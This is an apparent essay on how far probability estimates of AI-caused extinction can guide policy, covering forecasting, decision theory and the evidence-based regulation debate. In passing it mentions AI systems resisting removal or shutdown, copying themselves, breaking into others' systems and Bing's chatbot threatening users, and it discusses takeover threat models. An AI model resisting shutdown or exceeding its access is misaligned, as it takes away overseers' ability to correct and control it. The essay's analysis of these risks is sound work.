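*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends giving probabilities for one-time events. Much of his case is that numbers communicate likelihood more clearly than words. Experts might call both a crewed trip to Pluto by 2050 and one to the Andromeda galaxy "very unlikely", although the second would require new physics. Saying 5% or 25% avoids a string of follow-up questions. He adds that events superforecasters put at 23% happen closer to 23% of the time than 20%, so the extra digit is informative.

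Alexander uses Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, to answer people who think such numbers must be arbitrary. The group might give a president a 17% chance of impeachment, for example. Over many such questions, an oil trader who relied on their figures would do better than one who picked numbers at random or always added five points to theirs. He thinks the best name for a number that is useful in this way is the chance of the event. If critics insist on another word, he offers "shmrobability", and says his own shmrobability of AI destroying all humans before 2100 is 20%.

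The trader's success over many questions with known answers shows that people can give useful probabilities for one-off events, which Narayanan and Kapoor also accept. But it doesn't show that a 20% estimate of extinction risk is more useful than a 2% estimate, because researchers have so far been unable to use short-term accuracy to identify the better forecasters of long-term risk.

Alexander admits that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars landings or impeachments. He says that someone with no knowledge should answer 50%, and that people who find this absurd must know something, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. But complete ignorance doesn't imply 50%, because the starting figure depends on how someone describes the possibilities. If the possible outcomes are that AI kills everyone, rules over people, or does neither, treating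 them as equally likely gives extinction one chance in three.

Masrani, in *Probabilities Without Measurements*, objects to stating probabilities that have little data behind them. He worries that people who treat probabilities as beliefs can always replace missing data with an opinion and carry on calculating. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, he suggests that people instead propose several ideas, criticise them more thoroughly when the decision matters more, and act on the one that best survives criticism. This would remove false precision, but critics would still have to judge, in words instead of numbers, which objections are likely to be right.

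Yudkowsky gave a related warning in his 2008 essay "When (Not) to Use Probabilities". He regards the laws of probability as the standard for good reasoning, but he advised people not to invent a number from a feeling, calculate with it and then adopt the result. This advice is compatible with much of Alexander's defence. Saying "about 20%" describes an opinion more clearly than saying "quite possible", and it involves no calculation that could magnify an error. Yudkowsky's warning applies when someone multiplies six such estimates and adopts the product.

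### Pinker and Alexander in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate about AI, with money at stake. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He thought formal debates rewarded clever put-downs, and suggested betting on verifiable predictions instead of an audience's vote. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so his suggestion would limit betting to the earlier steps of the argument.

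Alexander concentrated on one of those steps in his reply to Pinker's letter. He argues that each generation of GPT models has been more capable than the last, that Pinker has doubted further improvement since 2019, and that no compelling argument places the limit just below human ability. He notes that GPT-4 could solve simple arithmetic problems that its predecessors had failed. This is the kind of argument from past cases that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. The cases are direct evidence about whether AI will become more capable, but not about how likely a more capable AI is to kill everyone, which accounts for most of the difference between Alexander's estimate and Pinker's.

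In November, Pinker returned to the estimate in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He writes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, which would make it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the next Republican presidential nomination. Pinker says that Alexander hasn't given dates, but the 20% in Alexander's defence of probabilities was for the period before 2100. Pinker also mentions that Alexander and his co-authors on *AI 2027* considered 2027 the most likely year, but in the passage he quotes from their scenario, AI kills humanity in mid-2030. The Rubio comparison is therefore between an event that could happen at any time this century and one that will be settled in 2028.

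*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a parody of the exchange, quotes Pinker calling Alexander's percentages "moods with decimal points." Pinker had made the same objection more soberly in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In a passage quoted in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, he writes that nobody can replay history thousands of times, so a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 for a rare event in a complex system is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence".

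Alexander could accept that description, since a subjective probability is by definition a measure of confidence. They disagree about whether that confidence depends on anything besides temperament. Carlsmith's account of his estimate supports both of them. It varied between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood, so the difference between 4% and 6% means little. But it didn't rise to 60%, because his reasons ruled that out for him. His figure therefore carries some information about those reasons, though perhaps only to within a factor of ten.

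### What forecasts do to people

Other critics worry more about how people use the numbers than about whether they mean anything. In his column on p(doom), Harford observes that people often make predictions to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation. He also describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but the company hadn't asked whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Harford wonders whether exchanging p(doom) estimates helps people start a serious discussion of AI or avoid one.

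A bare percentage does little to start that discussion. A chain of probabilities does more, because it at least lists the steps where someone might intervene. Harford's mainframe company would have learned more from a forecast that separately estimated which kinds of machine people would buy.

Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses and are often "wishful", because what people want affects what they expect. She also thinks that panic over forecasts of doom increases the danger, since frightened people may freeze or hand power to whoever promises them safety. She argues that people produce the future instead of predicting it. This counts against treating a forecast as fate, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. Forecasters should therefore say how they assume people will respond.

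A low probability of disaster can depend on the efforts to prevent it, as another reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrates. If astronomers expect an asteroid to hit the Earth but are sure that people will deflect it, the chance of a disaster is close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection mission for that reason. Astronomers can avoid the confusion by estimating the risk without a mission. The commenter sees no such baseline for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of developing a product. A forecaster can still give an estimate for a specific case, such as development at the current pace with no new laws.

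### The same 5% from different evidence

Alexander points out that 50% is the right answer both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction. He argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind it can ask. The economist John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Someone who knows that an urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls and someone who knows nothing about the mixture should both give drawing a white ball a probability of one half. But the first person's judgement has more evidence behind it, which Keynes called greater weight. New evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

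The beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate, shows how weight can affect resilience. Someone whose belief is Beta(a, b) behaves roughly as if she had already seen an event happen a times and fail to happen b times. Her probability that it happens next time is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 19) and Beta(50, 950) both give 5%, but the next observation changes that probability far more under Beta(1, 19).

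| | Beta(1, 19) | Beta(50, 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability now | 5% | 5% |
| After one more occurrence | 2/21 = 9.5% | 51/1,001 = 5.1% |
| After one more non-occurrence | 1/21 = 4.8% | 50/1,001 = 5.0% |
| Non-occurrences in a row needed to reach 1% | 80 | 4,000 |

Nobody can count repeated cases of human extinction, so a forecaster has to describe the resilience of her p(doom) in another way, such as by estimating how likely she is to change it and by how much. Suppose her p(doom) is 5% and she sees a one-in-four chance that next year's evidence will raise it to 14%. She must then expect it to fall to 2% on average in the other three-quarters of cases, because 0.25 × 14% + 0.75 × 2% = 5%. If she expects it to stay at 5% in those cases, her current estimate is too low. This approach requires only ordinary predictions about her own future opinion, which readers can check a year later, so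 it avoids Alexander's objection that "meta-probabilities" (probabilities of probabilities) are ill-defined outside toy examples.

Resilience can also come from stubbornness. Someone who decided years ago that AI is harmless may stay at 0.1% whatever happens, yet have no more evidence than someone who changes her mind every month. Anyone who gives a firm estimate therefore needs to explain what evidence makes it firm. In a paper that Narayanan and Kapoor mention, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that two forecasts with the same probability can have very different implications for policymakers. Two tests of confidence in the paper are whether an estimate has a sound basis in evidence and whether reasonable people's opinions fall within a narrow range. Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of existential risk from AI do poorly on both.

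### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some philosophers think that a person with little evidence should have an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of values that her evidence allows, instead of a single probability. When she multiplies ranges, the ratio of top to bottom grows quickly. If each of six steps has a probability between 40% and 80% given the earlier ones, the product lies between 0.4⁶ and 0.8⁶, or between 0.4% and 26%. The top of the range is twice the bottom at each step, but 64 times the bottom for the whole chain. To keep the final range within a factor of two, she would need a range as narrow as 57% to 64% for every step.

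Even the wide range supports conclusions that hold at every point within it. For instance, the six-step route is less likely than not, since even 26% is below one half. But we can't tell from this chain whether the risk is above or below 1%.

The philosopher James Joyce uses the example of a coin whose bias is completely unknown to defend stating ranges of probability. Someone who insists on precise probabilities might treat every possible bias as equally likely. She must then also treat every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, as equally likely. The chance of fewer than 17 heads is then 17/101, or 16.8%, so she must consider it slightly more likely than rolling a six with a fair die. Joyce finds it implausible that knowing nothing about a coin could justify such an exact comparison, and he thinks a set of probabilities represents her ignorance better. The same objection applies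 to a forecaster who claims to know that losing control of AI is slightly more likely than rolling a six.

Adam Elga, another philosopher, argues that ranges lead to bad choices. Suppose a woman's range for a claim runs from 10% to 80%, and she knows in advance that someone will offer her two bets, one right after the other.

- In the first bet, she loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
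- In the second bet, she wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Accepting both bets earns her $5 whatever happens. The first is favourable at any probability below 60% and the second at any probability above 40%, so anyone with a single probability will want at least one of them. But her range includes values at which each bet looks bad, so she seems free to refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5, which Elga considers irrational.

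Defenders of ranges can reply that someone offered the two bets should compare whole plans, and that refusing both is certainly worse than accepting both. Elga answers that refusing the first bet doesn't change what the second one pays, so it is hard to see why it should affect her choice about the second. The puzzle is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use ranges to make every decision. It is a weaker reason for a forecaster to hide how little she knows, since she can publish a range and still choose a single figure when she has to bet.

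Ranges also have practical faults. Their endpoints are themselves judgements, and widening the range by five points at each end, to 35% and 85%, changes the six-step result to between 0.2% and 38%. Bayes' rule can never narrow a range from 0 to 100%, so a person who starts with that seemingly modest range will learn nothing from any test or incident. Readers may also mistake disagreement among experts for the uncertainty of each one. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that the middle half of AI researchers in the December 2024 survey gave estimates between 1% and 25%, but a researcher who answered 1% or 25% may have been quite sure of that number.

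### Reporting a weak estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind an estimate. Alexander does some of this in *My AI Opinions*, where he gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, gives reasons for earlier and later dates, and calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest "blank spots" in his model. He says part of the chance he gives to very late dates comes from the possibility that he is wrong about everything.

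An estimate of existential risk needs a few more details, because readers can't wait for it to resolve. A useful report would state:

- the event and its deadline;
- what the forecaster assumes governments and companies will do;
- the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and whether data, theory or judgement supports it;
- the range that results from varying the steps, and an allowance for other routes and for errors in the argument;
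- how far the forecaster relied on other people's estimates;
- which observations would change the total, by how much, and how likely they are.

For example, a forecaster might put the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070 at 5%, assuming no worldwide ban. She could explain that the probabilities of her six steps multiply to 4%, that she added a percentage point for other routes, and that she finds totals from 0.5% to 25% reasonable. She could admit that the last two steps rest on her judgement alone, and that she would have said 3% if she hadn't read other people's estimates. She might also write that she would raise her estimate to 15% if an AI system kept operating for weeks despite attempts to remove it, and that she sees a 10% chance of this by 2030. A critic can then work out that she should lower her estimate to about 3.9% if it doesn't happen, and ask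 her in 2031 whether she did.

Most readers will see only the first line of such a report. In September 2026, reporters attached Coxon's deadline to Hubinger's ">10%" within days. A forecaster can make such a mix-up less likely by putting the event, the deadline and the range in the same sentence as the number: "My guess is a 5% chance, with a reasonable range of 0.5% to 25%, that AI permanently takes power from humanity by 2070 if nobody bans it."

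## How much should a weakly grounded estimate count in a decision?

Governments still have to decide what to do about the risk even when an estimate is carefully reported, such as 5% with a reasonable range of 0.5% to 25%. Economists usually compare options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 10% chance of winning $200 has an expected value of $20, so it's worth buying at $15 but not at $25.

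### The break-even test

Regulators can instead calculate how much a measure must reduce risk to justify its cost. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. An AI safety measure that costs $500 a person would therefore break even if it cut each person's chance of death by 500/10,000,000, or 0.005 percentage points.

That threshold doesn't depend on anyone's p(doom), but a lower risk makes it harder to reach. If the risk of extinction is 5%, the measure has to remove 1/1,000 of it. If the risk is 0.1%, the measure has to remove 1/20 of it, and if the risk is 0.001%, even removing all of it wouldn't justify spending $500. Someone who can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 10% can still support the measure if she is confident that it would remove at least 1/200 of the risk.

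The calculation counts only people who are alive now. Longtermists, who give great weight to future generations, would accept much higher costs. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the longtermist case is unsuitable for democratic governments because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

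The most detailed attempt at such an analysis for AI is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). He starts with the same $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 a person, more than a year of US economic output per head. He also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

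Jones's model assumes a 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He reports that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, although it was zero in a third of them.

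The main result fails the break-even test. Jones uses consumption of $56,000 a person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $88,000, while cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units, because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the cost of a ten-year programme as if it lasted one year. Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% would then be the right share for a 10% risk, and the 8.3% that Jones gives for a 0.5% risk would be right for a 5% risk. Below a risk of about 2.4%, optimal spending in the corrected model would be zero.

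Jones's case for heavy spending therefore holds if the risk is several per cent, but not at the 1% he considers a conservative starting point. At 1%, the first $500 spent per person reduces the risk by only about 0.003 percentage points, which is below the break-even threshold. The correction also makes the choice depend much more on the size of the risk, which nobody can estimate well. The model's figure for how much risk the spending removes is also a guess. A cheap, well-chosen measure might reduce the risk by much more per dollar than such a programme does on average.

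### The measure needs a chain of its own

Choosing a measure requires estimating how much it would reduce a risk, as well as how large the risk is. Suppose a law requires safety tests before a company releases a powerful model. For the law to prevent a catastrophe, the tests must detect the danger (30%), the company must act on the result (50%), rivals must not build an equally dangerous system instead (40%), and the fix must last (50%). The product is 3%, so the law would lower a 5% risk by 0.15 percentage points. That is thirty times the break-even threshold for $500, but all four numbers are judgements, open to the same errors as the steps in an argument for catastrophe.

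A measure can also raise the risk, which Jones's model rules out by assuming that spending can only help. Suppose a restriction on AI companies has a 25% chance of cutting a 5% risk by half a percentage point, a 15% chance of raising it by one point by handing the lead to a less careful developer, and otherwise no effect. The expected change is 0.15 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.5, an increase of 0.025 points, even though the restriction is more likely to lower the risk than to raise it. If the chance of raising the risk is 10% instead of 15%, the expected change is a reduction of 0.025 points, worth $2,500 a person, so a five-point difference in one judgement reverses the conclusion about whether the policy is a good one.

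### Pascal's mugging

Maximizing expected value can also lead to absurd decisions when a tiny probability is attached to an enormous outcome. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but whatever small probability you give his threat, he can name enough victims to make paying seem worthwhile.

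Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks such estimates should not be taken at face value. His GiveWell post *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. A beer-rating site he cites adjusts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the average rating, to each beer's real ones. The same formula would give the first restaurant 3.97 stars and the second 4.70.

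For charities, Karnofsky combines an estimate of how much good an action does with a prior, which is what someone would expect of such an action before seeing the estimate. If both have bell-shaped uncertainty, the combined figure is an average that gives more weight to the less uncertain one:

Adjusted value = (prior / prior variance + estimate / error variance) / (1 / prior variance + 1 / error variance)

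Suppose ordinary actions have an average value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that a new action is worth X, but so roughly that the claim's error also has a standard deviation of X. The formula then gives an estimate of X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the mugger weakens his case by naming more victims. If the claim of 10 came from a careful study with a standard error of 1, it would shrink only to 5.

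This result depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes very valuable actions almost impossible from the start. Suppose instead that one action in 1,000 is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth nothing. A rough method identifies the valuable one but also gives the same high score to 1% of the worthless ones. Out of 1,000 actions, about 11 then get the high score and only one deserves it, so an action with a high score has an expected value of about 91. Someone with this prior should still discount the claim of 1,000 by more than 90%, but the action's expected value remains far higher than an ordinary one's.

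### Is a 5% risk a mugging?

In Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Alexander agrees that arguments multiplying a tiny chance of preventing doom by an astronomical number of future lives are shaky, and says that people worried about AI seldom use or depend on them. He doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to tell one such tiny chance from another. A risk of several per cent is very different, because people buy insurance and cancel flights over smaller risks, and acting on it can pass the break-even test without counting astronomical numbers of future lives.

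A 5% risk of extinction doesn't mean that each action has a 5% chance of preventing extinction. Suppose a $10 billion programme would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. A donor who gives it $1,000 pays for a ten-millionth of the programme, so her share of the reduction is one in 10 billion. With eight billion people alive, that saves 0.8 lives on average. Her chance of making the difference is tiny, as in Pascal's mugging, but only because she is one of many contributors. A voter's chance of deciding an election is tiny for the same reason. Someone who thinks the whole programme is worthwhile has no reason to dismiss her share of it.

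Karnofsky's adjustment applies more directly to the claim that the programme would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Many programmes achieve less than their supporters expect, and that record provides a prior. The 5% is harder to adjust because there is no agreed prior to shrink it towards. If the forecaster has already considered how rarely predictions of doom come true, shrinking her estimate for that reason counts the same evidence twice.

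GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* defends the intuition that people should be slower to act when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action, even if their final probability, after every adjustment, is the same. This makes sense when waiting does little harm and is likely to bring better evidence, but it is a poor rule when waiting is itself dangerous.

### What a state owes the people it restricts

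In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor also object to using these estimates on grounds of political legitimacy. They write that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation and shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An explanation matters most when a policy is expensive and burdens some people more than others. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would address a speculative danger but hurt companies and researchers who benefit from such models. Telling them only that a panel's median estimate was 3% would not explain the ban.

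Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, who must justify their high estimates of the risk. They would apply the same scrutiny to low estimates only if someone used those to justify restrictions. They therefore think governments should prefer measures that make sense across many estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

But if a company's system has a real chance of killing everyone, the company is also imposing a danger on billions of people who never agreed to it, and many of them could reasonably reject the belief that the system is safe. A state that permits the project has taken a side, as it would by permitting a dam upstream of a town. A reader commenting on the essay made a similar point about the proposed test, asking whether policies shouldn't also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. A measure that passes the test at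 a 0.01% risk but does almost nothing at 10% isn't robust across that range.

The objection is still strong against using a p(doom) estimate alone as the legal ground for a ban. Governments can often give better grounds. For example, a rule requiring companies to report when their agents break into other people's systems can rest on break-ins that have already happened, which citizens can check without accepting anyone's forecast of extinction.

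### Unknown isn't the same as safe

Cowen, the economist who asked for a formal model of AI risk, draws a different conclusion from uncertainty. He argued in 2023 that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody could foresee those of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that society should "take the plunge". He described existential risk as one distant possibility among many. In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander summarizes this reasoning as a claim that the situation is completely uncertain and "Therefore, it’ll be fine."

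Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would find it comforting that they didn't know what to expect. A sceptic could list a hundred things the aliens might want, from trade to missionary work, and give "they kill us all" a probability of 1%, but that figure would depend entirely on how finely he divided the friendly possibilities.

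Past frequencies don't settle the question either, because each side can choose a reference class that suits it. A sceptic can say that none of about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed humanity. Alexander answers that more intelligent human species have replaced less intelligent ones about a dozen times. Anyone who relies on one of these classes has to explain why it fits AI better than the other.

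His reply shows that we can't infer "it's safe" from "we don't know", but we can't infer that the danger is large either. His own estimate at the time was 33%, and he agreed that such an estimate needs a specific argument to support it.

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell tries to make a case for caution with as few assumptions as possible. He argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He thinks a credible danger of this size deserves urgent research and some precautions, though he leaves open which ones.

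One commenter, fergusq, rejected the 1% figure, arguing that any particular decade has a far smaller chance of producing superintelligence and that recent progress isn't relevant because current models lack abilities superintelligence would need. He noted that Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of a computing machine's powers in 1843, about a century before anyone built a general-purpose digital computer. Chappell replied that Lovelace could have given rapid progress a 1% chance while being 99% sure of a setback. He thinks superintelligence is much more likely in a decade of surprising advances than in one picked at random. Fergusq also argued that AI safety already has plenty of money and that nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist.

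The break-even test shows which measures Chappell's premises can justify. Suppose the chance of superintelligence within ten years is 1%, and the chance that it then kills everyone is 10%. The combined risk is 0.1%, and a $500 measure would have to remove a twentieth of that risk to break even. Chappell's argument is therefore enough to justify inexpensive research and testing. Justifying a halt to AI development would require higher probabilities, or a much better account of what the halt would achieve.

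### Four rules and three options

Some decision rules are designed to work without a trusted probability. In the table, a government chooses between doing nothing, requiring companies to report and test their systems, and halting the development of more powerful AI for many years. Advanced AI turns out to be either easy or hard to control. The losses are invented and scaled so that doing nothing when control is hard has a loss of 100.

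| | Do nothing | Reporting and testing | Long halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if control is easy | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Loss if control is hard | 100 | 45 | 30 |
| Expected loss if "hard" has a 1% chance | 1.0 | 1.4 | 25.1 |
| Expected loss if "hard" has a 5% chance | 5.0 | 3.2 | 25.3 |
| Worst case | 100 | 45 | 30 |
| Largest regret | 70 | 15 | 25 |
| Expected loss stays at or below 10 up to | 10% | 20% | Never |

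Doing nothing has the highest expected value if the chance is 1%, and testing does if it is 5%. The two options are equally good at about 1.8%, and the halt becomes best only above 62%. A government that uses this rule therefore needs to know whether the chance is above or below about 2%, but not whether it is 5% or 50%, because testing is the best option at both.

The worst-case rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here is the halt. It would make the same choice if the chance that AI is hard to control were one in a billion, so any imaginable disaster can determine the decision, however unlikely it is. It also can't choose between options that might all end in extinction.

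Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the smallest loss available in the same situation. If control proves hard, the loss from testing is 15 more than the loss from the halt. If control proves easy, the loss from the halt is 25 more than the loss from doing nothing. Under minimax regret, the best option is the one with the smallest maximum regret, which here is testing. But adding an option that nobody wants can change the result. Suppose the government could also dismantle every large data centre, with a loss of 60 if control is easy and 5 if it is hard. The largest regret from testing then rises to 40, while that from the halt stays at 25, so the halt becomes the best option.

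Robust satisficing means setting an acceptable level of loss and choosing the option that meets it over the widest range of assumptions. With a limit of 10, testing is acceptable for any chance of hard control up to 20%. With a limit of 30, the halt is acceptable whatever that chance is, and it is the option chosen. The choice of limit therefore matters as much under this rule as the probability does under expected value.

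All four rules depend on estimates of what each measure would achieve, so a government that refuses to state a p(doom) still has to judge whether its policy works. If testing lowered the loss under hard control only to 90, minimax regret would lead to the halt. If the halt drove development to careless rivals and raised the loss from halting to 60, the worst-case rule would lead to testing.

### When nobody can tell which way a policy will push

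Cowen's argument has a stronger version than the one Alexander attacks. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, perhaps nobody can foresee the effects of restricting it either. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless form of cluelessness about an action's long-term effects from a serious one. Leaving home a minute early may change whom you meet, and over centuries it may change who is born. You have no more reason to expect good distant effects than bad ones, so you can ignore them. In the serious form, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a pause in AI development would give safety researchers more time, but it might also let less careful developers catch up, or let computing power accumulate so that progress is more sudden when it resumes.

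Andreas Mogensen considers a decision rule for someone who uses a range of probabilities. The rule excludes an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the range. He argues that, once distant effects count, this rule may not even require a donor to prefer a charity that distributes malaria nets to one that grants wishes to sick children.

The rule does better with the table, where a government might accept any chance of hard control between 1% and 10%. Doing nothing is better than testing at 1% and worse at 10%, so the rule permits both. Testing beats the halt throughout the range, so the rule excludes the halt. But it can do this only because the table gives each option definite losses. If the effect of testing could be anywhere from very helpful to harmful, the rule would exclude nothing.

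People have to act anyway, so it is reasonable to use a best guess rather than no guide at all, but the decision may then depend on a difference as small as that between a 10% and a 15% chance of a backfire. People can also look for measures with few serious arguments against them. Stronger defences against hacking, or checks on customers who order dangerous biological material, would reduce harm even if AI never became very powerful. Another option is to gather evidence first, although some safety research also helps developers build more capable systems.

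Being unable to predict what a pause would do is no reason to prefer the status quo, because letting AI companies continue at full speed also has unforeseeable effects.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

An open dispute began in 2025 over how much evidence a government should demand before it regulates. The year before, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors had called for AI policy based on scientific evidence, with a high standard of evidence for the risks behind any "highly committal" policy. Some Californian politicians and technology investors had made similar demands when they opposed new AI laws.

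Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of it and publish what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study easily measured harms more than others. And a system can work well until it fails, as the space shuttle Challenger did on nine flights before its last. If the chance of loss was one in 100 per flight, nine successes in a row had a probability of 91%, so they were hardly any evidence of safety.

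Casper and colleagues separate rules about what developers may do, which they call substantive, from rules about how they do it, which they call process rules. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can justify delaying substantive rules, but they see it as a reason not to delay process rules, since these produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 goals, including registration of the most powerful systems, outside risk assessments, incident reports, documented shutdown procedures and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the UK only one.

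They also criticised Bommasani's group for not disclosing the commercial ties of five of its members, including a Meta vice-president and founders of several AI companies. The critics compared calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's tactics. Undisclosed interests are a good reason to read an argument more carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

The two sides agree more than the accusation suggests. In July 2025 Bommasani and nineteen co-authors, including Narayanan, published new proposals that listed many of their company ties. They too warned that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction. They recommended testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for independent researchers, all similar to goals on Casper's list. Both groups now want governments to help produce evidence. The original demand for strong proof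 applied mainly to policies that are hard to reverse.

People still disagree about how much the process rules burden companies. Casper and colleagues call the cost of mistakenly making a company register a system "practically negligible", and they note that leading developers have already promised to do much of what they propose. But a small company may find an outside assessment expensive, and a slow assessment can delay a release for months. Casper and colleagues also intend the required documents to expose careless companies to legal action, which would improve companies' incentives but add legal risk to the burden of paperwork.

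### Measures that governments can undo

A weak estimate can carry more weight when a mistake is easy to correct. Suppose an experiment could reveal whether control is easy or hard before the government in the table has to choose. The government would then do nothing if control is easy and halt development if it is hard. At a 5% chance of hard control, its expected loss would fall from 3.2 to 1.5, so the experiment would be worth up to 1.7 points. At a 1% chance, the loss would fall from 1.0 to 0.3, making the experiment worth up to 0.7 points. Two officials who put the chance at 5% and 1% should therefore both accept a loss of 0.5 points to run the experiment, even though the second would otherwise do nothing.

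Waiting for more evidence helps only if it arrives in time to act on. An incident report is useful if the next AI system is slightly more dangerous than the last, but not if the first serious failure is irrecoverable. People who expect a sudden takeover therefore have a consistent reason to ask for burdensome measures before the evidence is in. But they need strong support for that expectation, because their argument depends mostly on it.

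Reversibility can also favour the stricter choice. A government that delays the open release of a model can allow it later, but nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. But a long halt may do lasting damage even if it is easy to repeal, because researchers could leave the country or a less careful rival could take the lead.

Governments can postpone some of these choices by agreeing on conditions in advance. Other fields already use such if-then rules, and Bommasani and his co-authors recommend them for AI because people who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. A rule might require companies to suspend the release of a model if independent testers find that it can copy itself and resist shutdown. It should also specify what evidence would end the suspension, so that a company knows what it must show and a cautious regulator can't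 extend it indefinitely.
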